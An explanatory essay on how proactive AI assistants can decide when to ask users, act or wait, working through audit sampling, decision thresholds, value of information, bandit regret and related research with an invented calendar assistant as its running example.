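The general rule is to weight each label by 1/π, where π is the probability that the assistant asks about that suggestion. Here π is 1 for the doubtful suggestions and 1/8 for the others. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson method. The Horvitz in the name is not the Horvitz who designed LookOut.

The estimate matches the true 89.6% exactly only because the random sample of 100 in this example has 97 correct answers. Another sample might have 95 or 99. The standard error of the share correct in the sure-looking group is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 100), or 1.7 points. That group makes up 80% of all suggestions, and the other group adds no sampling error because the assistant asked about every member of it. The standard error for overall precision is therefore 0.8 × 1.7, or about 1.4 points. Adjusting for the fact that the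 sample covers an eighth of the sure-looking group lowers it to 1.3.

The assistant could measure precision slightly better with the same 300 questions by asking about 175 sure-looking suggestions and 125 doubtful ones, each chosen at random, which would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points. But it would have no answer for the other 75 doubtful suggestions and would have to decide by itself what to do about them.

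The weighting works only if the assistant could have asked about every suggestion and the developers know how likely it was to do so. If it never asks about flights, π is 0 for flights and no weight can make up for the missing labels. Questions that the user ignores cause a similar problem, even if the developers chose the questions at random. Suppose she always answers when the entry was wrong, because it annoyed her, but only half the time when it was right. She would then answer about 51 of the 100 audit questions, 48 of them about correct entries, and the estimate for the group would drop from 97% to 94%.

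### How many audit questions it takes

Suppose the assistant may keep adding sure-looking entries without asking only if its developers can show that more than 95% of them are correct. Even if the true share is 97%, finding 97 correct entries in an audit of 100 wouldn't be convincing, because an assistant that was right exactly 95% of the time would do at least that well in about one in four such audits.

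A standard test would limit the risk of passing such an assistant to 5%. With n audit questions and a normal approximation, the assistant passes if its share of correct answers is above

0.95 + 1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / n)

An assistant that is right 97% of the time has an even chance of passing when this bar is at 0.97, which takes about 320 questions. To have four chances in five, it needs

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.97 × 0.03)) / 0.02]² ≈ 630

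These figures are right if the developers want to draw conclusions about future suggestions of the same kind. If they care only about the 800 suggestions already made, they need to ask fewer questions, because each one leaves fewer suggestions unchecked. The finite-population correction replaces the sample size n with n / (1 + (n − 1) / 800).

| Chance of passing | Questions, for future suggestions | Questions, for these 800 only |
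|---|---|---|
| One in two | 320 | 230 |
| Four in five | 630 | 350 |

At half a minute each, 630 questions would take the user over five hours to answer, and 350 would take almost three. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the developers would do differently based on the answers.

The test needs many questions because the difference is only two percentage points, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. A test with only about 80 questions would have a four-in-five chance of showing that the same assistant is right more than 90% of the time. A company could also spread the questions over many users, but it would then learn how often the assistant is right on average and might miss that it is usually wrong about Ruth.

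### Combining a few answers with many predictions

A model judge can label all 1,000 suggestions without taking any of the user's time, but its labels may be biased. The user's answers are unbiased but scarce. Statisticians have developed ways to combine the two, and one family of methods goes by the name of prediction-powered inference. The basic formula is:

precision ≈ (share of all suggestions the judge approves) − (judge's average overestimate among the audited ones)

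Suppose a judge approves 98% of correct suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, and so approves 920 of the 1,000, for an estimated precision of 92%. The assistant then asks the user about 100 suggestions chosen at random from the 1,000. On average, these will include 4.2 wrong suggestions that the judge approved and 1.8 correct ones that it rejected. The judge therefore approves 2.4 too many in every 100, and the corrected estimate is 92 − 2.4 = 89.6%.

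With 100 random answers, using the judge reduces the standard error from 3.1 points to 2.4, which would otherwise take almost 160 questions. The judge doesn't have to be right about what Ana wanted, because her answers measure how often it is wrong and the formula subtracts that error.

The gain depends on the quality of the judge. If the judge approves everything, as GPT-4o nearly did for Lu and colleagues, the result is the same as with the 100 answers alone. A judge that disagreed with the user about 11% of suggestions, as often as the PRISM judge disagreed with its volunteers, would make the estimate slightly less certain than if the developers had ignored it. The assistant is wrong only about 10% of the time, so the judge's mistakes would add more noise than its verdicts remove. More refined versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor judge's verdicts less weight.

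The correction also applies only to the users and period the audit covered. If Ruth starts using the assistant, the judge may make quite different mistakes about her, and measuring them requires her own answers.

### Autonomy earned by a track record

An assistant that has usually guessed right seems justified in asking its user less often. Pattie Maes proposed such a rule in *Agents That Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), an article that Nathani and colleagues count among the foundations of research on proactive assistants. Her assistants handled email, meetings and similar chores, and learned by watching their users. When a new message arrived, the assistant searched its memory for similar situations and predicted that the user would do the same thing as before. Its confidence was higher if it found many close matches and the user had done the same thing in each.

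The user set two thresholds for this confidence. Above the lower "tell-me" threshold, the assistant suggested an action and waited for approval. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted alone and kept a report for the user to read later. An assistant could therefore begin by watching, then make suggestions, and eventually take over a task.

Some current products let the user decide whether the assistant should keep asking, as Claude Code does with its "don't ask again" option. Gemini Spark still asks before it adds calendar events, and Nathani and colleagues' experimental assistant asks before every task. The user must then decide on each proposal, but that decision can also provide a label.

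A rule that lets the assistant act alone after 20 approvals in a row is less strict than it sounds. An assistant that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting its first 20 suggestions right, and if it can keep trying, it will reach a run of 20 after about 72 suggestions on average. To show that it is right more than 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of error, it would need to get its first 59 suggestions right. Even an assistant that is right 97% of the time would manage that only about one time in six.

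A bigger problem arises once the assistant has earned enough trust to act on its own, because it stops asking the user questions and no longer gets her answers. Under Maes's rule, the user also stops doing the task herself, so the assistant has no new examples to learn from. She can still read its report or delete an entry, but only if she chooses to check its work.

Suppose the invented assistant has shown that 97% of its sure-looking entries are correct and now adds them silently. A few months later, Ana's family sets up a shared calendar, and she no longer wants family appointments on her own calendar. Only 85% of the sure-looking entries are now correct, but the emails and the assistant's scores look the same as before. Its record still shows 97% because every label in it dates from before the change.

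One remedy is to let confidence fade with time. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, do this for the opposite situation, in which a program receives advice and has to judge the adviser's reliability. Their method assumes a small probability that this reliability changes at each step. If no new advice arrives, the program's estimate drifts back towards treating every level of reliability as equally likely.

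The same idea applies to the assistant's record. In the simplest version, the record is either still valid or out of date, and each week there is a probability t that it switches from one to the other. If the assistant starts with a belief b that its record is valid, its belief after n weeks without labels is

1/2 + (b − 1/2) × (1 − 2t)ⁿ

With b = 98% and t = 2%, the belief falls to 67% after half a year. The formula is crude because it assumes that an outdated record is as likely to become valid again as a valid one is to go out of date, and somebody has to choose t. But allowing for change may lower performance only slightly when nothing changes. In one of Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulated exploration tasks, when the adviser's reliability stayed the same, a program that allowed a 5% chance of change at each step scored 26.0 points, and one that assumed no change scored 26.3.

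The assistant can lower its confidence as its record ages, but to find out whether Ana has changed, it has to keep asking some audit questions after it has earned the right to act alone. Asking about one in 20 of its next 800 high-confidence entries would mean 40 questions and take 20 minutes of her time. If four or more of those 40 entries were wrong, it could go back to asking every time. This would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if nothing had changed. If the share of correct entries had fallen to 85%, the audit would detect the drop 87% of the time, but it would miss a fall to 93% about 70% of the time.

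## When to wait, when to ask and when to act

Suppose audits have shown that the invented assistant is right 97% of the time when a suggestion looks sure and 60% of the time when it looks doubtful. For each new suggestion, it still has to choose between adding the entry, asking the user and doing nothing. Horvitz worked out a rule for this choice when he described LookOut. The program computes the average value of each option, given the probability that it has guessed right, and picks the one with the highest value.

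### Two thresholds

Leave questions aside at first, and let p be the probability that the suggestion is correct. The utilities in Horvitz's four-cell table then give:

value of acting = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G)

value of not acting = p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G)

Both values change in a straight line as p rises. Not acting is better when the guess is certainly wrong and acting is better when it is certainly right, so the lines cross somewhere in between. Setting the two values equal gives the crossing point:

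p* = h / (h + b)

Here h is the harm of acting when the user didn't want it, and b is the benefit of acting when she did. In the invented example, h is 10 minutes and b is 2 minutes, so p* is 10/12. An assistant that can't ask questions should add an entry only if it is more than 83% likely to be right.

Horvitz then adds asking as a third option. Asking someone who doesn't want help usually does less damage than acting, but asking someone who does want it is usually less useful than just acting. If the user answers truthfully and the assistant does what she says, the options are worth this many minutes:

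- acting: 2p − 10(1 − p) = 12p − 10
- asking: 2p − 0.5
- waiting: 0

The assistant should wait when p is below 25%, ask when p is from 25% to 95%, and act when p is above 95%.

The assistant weighs the half minute a question takes against the chance of saving the user two minutes when its confidence is near 25%, and against the chance of sparing her a 10-minute mistake when its confidence is near 95%. If a question takes c minutes, the thresholds for asking and for acting are c/2 and 1 − c/10.

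Here is what different policies would save the user over the 1,000 suggestions, in minutes:

| Policy | 800 sure-looking | 200 doubtful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 1,312 | −560 | 752 |
| Always ask | 1,152 | 140 | 1,292 |
| Act if sure, wait if doubtful | 1,312 | 0 | 1,312 |
| Act if sure, ask if doubtful | 1,312 | 140 | 1,452 |

The last policy follows the thresholds, and it saves almost twice as much time as always acting. Most of that improvement comes from not adding doubtful entries unasked. An assistant that never asked, but stayed silent when in doubt, would still save 1,312 minutes, slightly more than one that always asked.

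An assistant that always knew what the user wanted would save her 1,792 minutes. The best policy saves 340 minutes less, because 24 of the entries that looked certain are wrong and waste 240 minutes, and the 200 questions take another 100.

### How the thresholds move

If a question costs Ana 15 seconds between tasks but a minute and a half when she is concentrating, the assistant should treat the same suggestion differently at different moments:

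| Question cost | Wait below | Act above | Sure-looking (97%) | Doubtful (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 12.5% | 97.5% | Ask | Ask |
| 30 seconds | 25% | 95% | Act | Ask |
| 1 minute 30 seconds | 75% | 85% | Act | Wait |
| Over 1 minute 40 seconds | 83% | 83% | Act | Wait |

The thresholds c/2 and 1 − c/10 meet when c is 1 minute 40 seconds. If a question takes longer than that, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant returns to the single threshold of 83%.

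The harm of a wrong action also varies. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action bothers a user more when she is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and less when her screen is large enough for an extra window. When she is in a hurry, failing to help does her more harm, so the threshold falls. In the invented example, if a wrong entry wasted 20 minutes instead of 10, the assistant would need to be 97.5% sure before acting, so it should ask about the sure-looking suggestions too.

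LookOut came with default utilities, but its users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Someone who sets a threshold is still judging how good or bad each outcome would be, even if she doesn't think of it that way. If answering a question takes half a minute and she tells the assistant to act only when it is 99% sure, she is treating a wrong entry as a 50-minute loss.

### The value of an answer

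The threshold rule covers one yes-or-no question about one action. To compare different questions, an assistant needs the *value of information*. This is how much an answer is expected to improve a decision, before accounting for the drawbacks of getting the answer.

For a calendar entry, a truthful answer lets the assistant add the entry only if the user wants it, which is worth 2p minutes on average. Without an answer, the assistant would take the better of waiting (0) and acting (12p − 10). The value of the answer is the difference:

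2p − max(0, 12p − 10)

Asking about a doubtful suggestion is worth 1.2 minutes, more than the half minute the question takes. If the suggestion looks sure, the value drops to 0.3 minutes, so the assistant shouldn't ask. The value peaks at 1 minute 40 seconds, when p is 83%, so a question that takes longer than that is never worth asking.

An answer has no value if it can't change what the assistant does. The assistant would make the same entry whoever was coming to the dinner, so it has no reason to ask who else is coming, even though the answer might resolve a lot of uncertainty. It also gains nothing by asking about a doubtful suggestion when the user approves almost everything, like the earlier user who said "yes" to 86% of wrong suggestions. Even after her "yes", a doubtful suggestion is only 63% likely to be correct, below the 83% needed to justify adding it. The assistant should therefore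 wait whatever she answers, so the question wastes half a minute.

If the assistant obeyed her anyway, asking about all 200 doubtful suggestions would leave her about 555 minutes worse off, which is almost as bad as adding them all without asking.

### Language models that estimate the value

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this idea into a procedure for language models. Let θ be something the user might want, b(θ) the probability that she wants it, and U(θ, a) how well action a would serve her if she did. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

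V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

For a question q with possible answers y, the value of information is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) × V(b_y) − V(b)

where b_y is what the assistant would believe after hearing y. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It considers a small set of questions with a fixed choice of answers.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is, imagines receiving it and revises the probabilities.
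4. It computes how much better its best action would be on average after an answer, and subtracts the cost of the question.
5. If the best question has a positive net value, it asks that question and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. The models had to guess which of 100 animals someone had in mind, diagnose one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, predict which of three flights a traveller would prefer, and buy products from an online shop after the researchers had removed details from the customer's request. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a correct animal guess earned 1, so the same question could be worth asking in the diagnosis task but not in the animal game.

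Dong and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings for these and report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This is a good result, because a designer wouldn't normally know the best setting in advance.

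It did less well when questions were expensive. These are Gemini's scores on the animal and disease tasks combined:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

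With accurate probabilities, the method should do at least as well on average as never asking, because it allows for not asking. When the penalty for asking was highest, it did worse. Unless that was chance, the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

The filter in Zhang and colleagues' customer service tests, which failed to reduce the burden on users, was adapted from this procedure. The demand on users' attention was slightly higher with the filter than without one (30.7 against 29.5 on their scale). The filter estimated how much a question would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, not how much it would improve the result. It also let a question through after rejecting it twice. Among the questions it approved, its estimates did not correlate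 with an independent judge's ratings of the questions' value.

### Looking it up or being corrected

An assistant can sometimes find the answer without asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can search for missing information before it submits a question to a person. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of searches have failed, and that number rises with the fee for submitting a question. In one example, the agent should ask immediately if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

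The calendar assistant could search Ana's sent mail for a reply to the host before asking her about Friday's dinner. If searches like this settled 60 of the 200 doubtful cases, she would spend half an hour less answering questions.

The assistant can also act first and let the user correct the result. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, extend the calculation to include this option. To evaluate an action, their assistant, REVOIR, also estimates how the user might correct it, how much effort the correction would take her and how much better its next attempt would be. It asks only if asking still has the higher expected value.

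In a household planning task with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model the researchers trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, simulated users could correct an answer after receiving it. REVOIR then often concluded that asking first was no better than answering and waiting for a correction.

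The invented example gives the same result if mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose the assistant drafts entries and the user can discard a wrong one in less than 40 seconds. A half-minute question is then never the best choice, whatever the probability, because the assistant can learn the same thing by drafting the entry. But this holds only if she sees the draft. A wrong entry that she doesn't notice can still make her turn down an invitation, which is a far greater loss than 40 seconds.

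### Suggestions that compete for attention

The threshold rule treats each suggestion as if it were the only one. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* that this causes trouble in practice. Their assistant, GUMBO, builds a list of statements about the user from screenshots of her computer, gives each a confidence score, and then looks for ways to help. For example, after one of the researchers received a wedding invitation, GUMBO found him a place to rent a suit within his budget.

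To decide whether to show a suggestion, GUMBO applies Horvitz's rule with numbers from a language model. The model estimates the probability P that the user would find the suggestion useful, the benefit B if she does, the cost F of showing a useless one, and the cost M of holding back a useful one. GUMBO shows the suggestion if

P × B − (1 − P) × F > −P × M

which is the same as P > F / (B + F + M).

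Too many suggestions still got through. Shaikh and colleagues explain that the rule doesn't account for a suggestion being worth less when the user is already looking at several others. They added a limit of one suggestion per minute.

The estimates themselves may have made this worse. If a model counts the two minutes saved by a calendar entry as the benefit of adding it, and counts them again as the cost of holding it back, the threshold falls from 10/12 (83%) to 10/14 (71%).

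Questions that are each worth asking alone can leave the user worse off when there are many of them. Suppose an assistant has ten suggestions for Ana in one day and is unsure about each. The first question takes half a minute of her time, and each later one takes a quarter of a minute more than the one before because she is getting tired of them. If an answer is worth 1.2 minutes, the assistant should ask three questions and drop the rest, for a net gain of 1.35 minutes. If it assumed that every question took half a minute, it would ask all ten and leave her 4.25 minutes worse off.

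A fixed limit prevents the worst of this, but it can also block a good suggestion because a mediocre one came first. It would be better to ask the most valuable questions first and raise the threshold for asking after each one, though the designers would have to find out how quickly their users tire.

### Asking at the right point in a long task

Adding a dinner to a calendar takes one step, but an assistant that plans a trip or repairs software may take dozens. It can ask the user a question at any point, but the answer helps less once the assistant has done a lot of work on a wrong assumption.

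Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If 60% of those actions depend on a guess about the goal, learning the real goal can be worth at most 40% of what it would have been worth at the start.

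They tested this by removing a piece of information from each task and supplying it at a chosen point in the agent's work, in more than 6,000 runs across four models and 84 task versions. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for short tasks that involve several software tools and for repairs to real software.

| When the agent got the information | Goal (tool tasks) | Data source (tool tasks) | Goal (repairs) | Data source (repairs) |
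|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal early raised success by 38 percentage points, but learning it halfway through raised it by only four. A question about the goal could easily be worth asking at the start but not later. Learning which data to use helped less than learning the goal at the start, but its benefit declined more gradually.

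Gulati and colleagues also claim that clarification after the halfway point is worse than none, but their figures support this only in places. It may be true of clarification about the data source in tool tasks, where success fell to 25%, but in software repairs even very late information was much better than nothing. Each column rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so differences of a few points mean little. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, the agents failed so often that timing made no clear difference.

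An assistant planning a trip should therefore find out whether it is for business before booking anything. It can leave the choice of seat until later.

A question can also come too early for the user. Ana can't say whether she wants Friday's dinner on her calendar until she has finished reading the invitation. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before they accepted help with scheduling, though this time levelled off as messages got longer still. LookOut delayed its offers accordingly.

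### How often agents ask

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. Every task was missing information that a simulated user would supply on request.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

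When the models did ask, they usually asked too late for an answer about the goal to help much. Claude completed 11% of its tasks and GPT-5.2 only 3%, so asking more often didn't guarantee success. But the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that Claude asked better questions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

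The threshold rule predicts roughly this, because complex tasks leave more room for wrong guesses and a mistake can spoil more work, so more decisions should fall in the range where asking is best. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To find out, Anthropic would need to know how often an answer changed what Claude Code did next.

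Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for stopping. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only some of these stops are about what the user wants. A program without a password it needs, for example, can't continue, however high its confidence about the user's wishes.

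Experienced users seem to prefer correcting Claude Code as it works over approving its actions in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. This approach makes sense if mistakes are easy to spot and reverse, as they often are in programming. Anthropic warns that the same habits may develop more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

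### When the probability is wrong

All these calculations depend on p, which the assistant may estimate wrongly. An error matters more when p is close to a threshold. Asking about the doubtful suggestions is the best choice whether 30% or 90% of them are correct, so the 60% estimate could be far off without changing that choice. The sure-looking group's 97% is only two points above the threshold for acting, so even a small overestimate could make acting the wrong choice.

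If only 90% of the sure-looking suggestions were correct, acting on them would save the user 640 minutes and asking about them would save 1,040. An assistant that still believed 97% were correct would act, and the user would save 400 minutes less than if it had asked. If 97% are correct and the assistant asks out of caution, the user saves only 160 minutes less than if it had acted.

Overconfidence is common, as Kaddour and colleagues found with coding agents that reviewed their own repairs. Shaikh and colleagues got better results when they asked 18 people to check statements about themselves, like those GUMBO makes but drawn from their email. People judged 76% of the statements accurate, including all of those given the highest confidence. But an assistant can know that someone is going to a wedding and still guess wrongly that she wants help finding a suit.

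An accurate average can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose 60 of the 800 sure-looking suggestions are invitations from friends, and only 42 of those are correct. The 800 are still 97% correct overall. But acting on the 60 invitations loses the user 96 minutes, while asking about them would save her 54. An assistant that learned to distinguish invitations from the other suggestions, and asked about them instead of acting, would therefore save her another 150 minutes without being any more accurate overall.

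If the assistant doesn't know whether the true share is 97% or 90%, it can average the two, weighted by how likely each one is. Acting is best only if that average is above 95%, so the assistant should ask about every sure-looking suggestion if it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that the true share is 90%.

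## Asking now in order to know later

Under the threshold rule, the assistant considers each suggestion separately, so it never asks about one that looks sure. Acting on such a suggestion saves the user 1.64 minutes on average, and asking first saves 1.44, so each question loses her 0.2 minutes. But her answer is also a label that the assistant can use in every later decision about suggestions of the same kind. With 799 more sure-looking suggestions to come, the answer makes up for the lost time if it saves her an average of 0.015 seconds on each.

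### Answers that only matter together

Suppose the designers think there is a 90% chance that 97% of the sure-looking suggestions are correct, and a 10% chance that only 90% are. The weighted average is 96.3%, which is above the 95% threshold, so the assistant acts.

One answer can't change this. If the user says a suggestion was wrong, Bayes' rule raises the chance of the lower figure from 10% to 27%, and the average falls to 95.1%, which is still above the threshold. If she says it was right, the assistant only becomes more confident. An assistant that considers one question at a time will therefore conclude that an answer has no value for its later decisions, so it will never ask and won't find out if the true figure is 90%.

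Now suppose that it asks about the first 100 sure-looking suggestions whatever happens, and goes on asking about the other 700 only if at least seven of the 100 were wrong. Compared with acting every time, this changes the user's savings as follows, in minutes:

| True share correct | First 100 | Other 700 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | −20 | −4 | −24 |
| 90% | +50 | +309 | +359 |

If the true share is 97%, the questions waste 20 minutes, and the assistant has a 3% chance of continuing to ask needlessly because of bad luck. If the true share is 90%, the assistant has an 88% chance of noticing. Weighting the two totals by 90% and 10% respectively gives an average gain of 14 minutes. With 8,000 suggestions ahead instead of 800, the average gain from the same 100 questions would be almost five hours.

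*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in general terms. One more observation usually doesn't change which option looks best, so an agent that considers only the value of the next observation stops asking too early.

### Regret

Researchers study this kind of learning with the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and must decide which one to play each time. To compare strategies, researchers use *regret*, the difference between what the gambler won and what she would have won by always playing the best machine. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, show that when payouts are random, the average version of this is

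regret = Σᵢ Δᵢ × (expected number of times she plays machine i)

where Δᵢ is how much less machine i pays on average than the best one. For example, if only 90% of the sure-looking suggestions are correct, acting saves the user half a minute less per suggestion than asking does. An assistant that acts on 300 of them before it switches to asking has a regret of 300 × 0.5 = 150 minutes.

Some regret is unavoidable, because nobody can find the best option without trying others. But if total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

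A popular strategy for bandit problems is optimism, where the gambler assumes that each machine is as good as the evidence allows and plays the one that looks best. If it pays less than she assumed, she lowers her estimate and tries another. This works because she sees what each play pays. The calendar assistant often can't tell how good its guess was, because many entries get no reaction.

### Paying to see the result

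In active reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward for each action but sees the reward only if it pays a fee, c. Krueger and colleagues add these fees to the regret:

regret = expected sum of (best average reward − reward received + c if the program paid to look)

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments. Having doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, but an ordinary bandit method can't identify that point because it doesn't account for the fee.

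Several standard methods never give up reward for information. An optimistic program picks the most favourable world that fits the evidence and acts as if it were real. Because it treats that world as known, it has nothing to gain from information. Thompson sampling, which picks a plausible world at random and acts as if that were real, fails for the same reason. Methods that learn the value of each action by trial and error learn not to look, because "act and look" always yields c less reward than "act".

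In a bandit problem with a fee for each question, the best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If a question isn't worth the fee now, it won't be worth it at the next decision either, because the program will have learned nothing more and will have fewer decisions left in which to use the answer.

It is hard to decide when to stop paying for observations. Under Krueger and colleagues' rule, the program estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change its choice, multiplies that number by the fee, and pays only if the result is small compared with the expected loss from committing now. In simulations with 10,000 decisions, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it handled a range of fees better than the others did.

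A program that plans further ahead can still ask too few questions. Schulze and Evans tested one that simulates possible futures before each choice, and it asked far too little. It asked only if asking led to better results in its simulations, but in those simulations it chose its later actions without using the answer. They fixed this by letting the program learn from simulated answers within its simulations. The improved version came close to the best possible performance on small problems.

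These models assume a constant fee, rewards that don't change over time, and immediate answers. Krueger and colleagues also allow questions only about the current action, whereas the calendar assistant could ask on Sunday about everything it added during the week. The assistant's fee also works differently, because a half-minute question asked before adding an entry prevents some mistakes. The net loss is therefore only 0.2 minutes when 97% of the suggestions are correct.

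### A corridor with a button

Sometimes a program has to take an extra step before it can see its rewards. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, illustrate this with a robot-like agent in a corridor. There is a small coin at the left end, near where the agent starts, and a large coin at the right end. The agent can press a button to make the coins' values visible, but pressing it carries a penalty. The agent receives the value of any coin it collects, whether or not it can see that value.

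If the values are always visible, an optimistic agent takes the left coin, finds that it is small, and tries elsewhere until it finds the large one. If the values are hidden, it takes the left coin and learns nothing, so its high estimate doesn't change. Because the right coin looks equally good but is further away, the agent collects the small coin forever and never presses the button. The best policy in the long run is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent can learn this only by pressing it first.

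Parisi and colleagues' solution separates learning about rewards from collecting them. Periodically, but less often as it gains experience, the agent seeks out the combination of place and action it has tried least, even if it expects nothing good there. The rest of the time it does what looks best. They prove that this eventually leads to the best policy if the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing, and if there is some way to see every reward.

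The second condition fails if a user never answers questions and never edits or deletes anything. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) calls such cases unsolvable. In its example, an agent can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it will never see, which may be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. An optimistic agent would keep going left, hoping to find out. The paper's agent tries going left for long enough to establish that it can't see the result, then assumes the worst and takes the gold.

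Assuming the worst gives the agent the best guaranteed outcome, and there is a proven limit on how much experience it needs to reach it. But the agent may be giving up a large reward. A calendar assistant that assumed the worst would stop adding entries for a user who never reacts, even if she had been happy with all of them.

### When acting reveals the truth

Suppose that Ana checks every new entry and deletes the ones she doesn't want. Each time the assistant adds something, it learns whether it was right without having to ask, but it learns nothing when it adds nothing. Researchers call this apple tasting, after the example of a packing plant worker who can find out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it, after which it can't be sold.

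*Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives credit card fraud as a real example. A company learns whether a payment was fraudulent by investigating it, but gets no immediate information about the payments it lets through. Spam filters have the opposite problem, according to *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023), because users report unwanted messages in the inbox but rarely check the spam folder for good ones.

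In this situation it can be worth acting on a guess slightly below the threshold, which is 83% for an assistant that can't ask questions. Adding an entry that is 80% likely to be correct leaves the user 24 seconds worse off on average than doing nothing, but it gets the assistant a label.

How much the assistant has to experiment depends on what the user wants. Suppose she wants entries from every sender except one. The assistant can add everything, and her first deletion identifies the exception, so it makes only one mistake. If she wants entries from only one sender, an assistant that adds nothing never learns who it is, and one that adds everything is wrong about almost every message. In this second case, if the number of possible senders is unlimited, even the best method makes a number of mistakes that grows with the square root of the number of messages.

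Raman and colleagues prove that when the user follows some exact rule, the worst-case number of mistakes stops growing, grows like √T, or grows like T. They also study noisy labels, where no rule fits perfectly and regret is the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule. Regret grows like √T, apart from a logarithmic factor, if the set of possible rules is simple enough to learn when the truth is always visible.

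Grant and Leslie let the two kinds of mistake differ in severity and let the probability depend on d features of each item. They prove that Thompson sampling has an average regret of order √(d × T × log T). Thompson sampling never accepts a penalty to get an answer in active reinforcement learning, but it works well here because an action it would take even if it learned nothing also reveals the truth.

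### Offers that the user can refuse

By accepting or refusing an offer, a user shows the assistant something about what she wants, without any extra effort. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) analyse this case in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, using what they call helper actions. The user has a hidden goal, such as reaching a particular folder on her computer. Before each of her steps, the assistant offers a shortcut. She takes it if it suits her goal and otherwise carries on as she would have done without the offer.

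An assistant that knew the goal would never have an offer refused, so regret is simply the number of refusals. Fern and colleagues prove that a simple strategy keeps it low. The assistant lists the goals that still fit what the user has done, and offers the step that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities. Each refusal then removes at least half of the remaining probability:

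- If the offer suited at least half of it, the refusal rules all of that out.
- If it suited less than half, so did whatever step the user took instead, and only the goals that fit her step remain.

With 16 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most four wrong offers before finding the right one. In general, the expected number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the goals, −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g), which is lower when some goals are much more likely than others. If the assistant starts with the wrong probabilities, this limit rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the assumed ones, which measures how wrong the assumed ones are.

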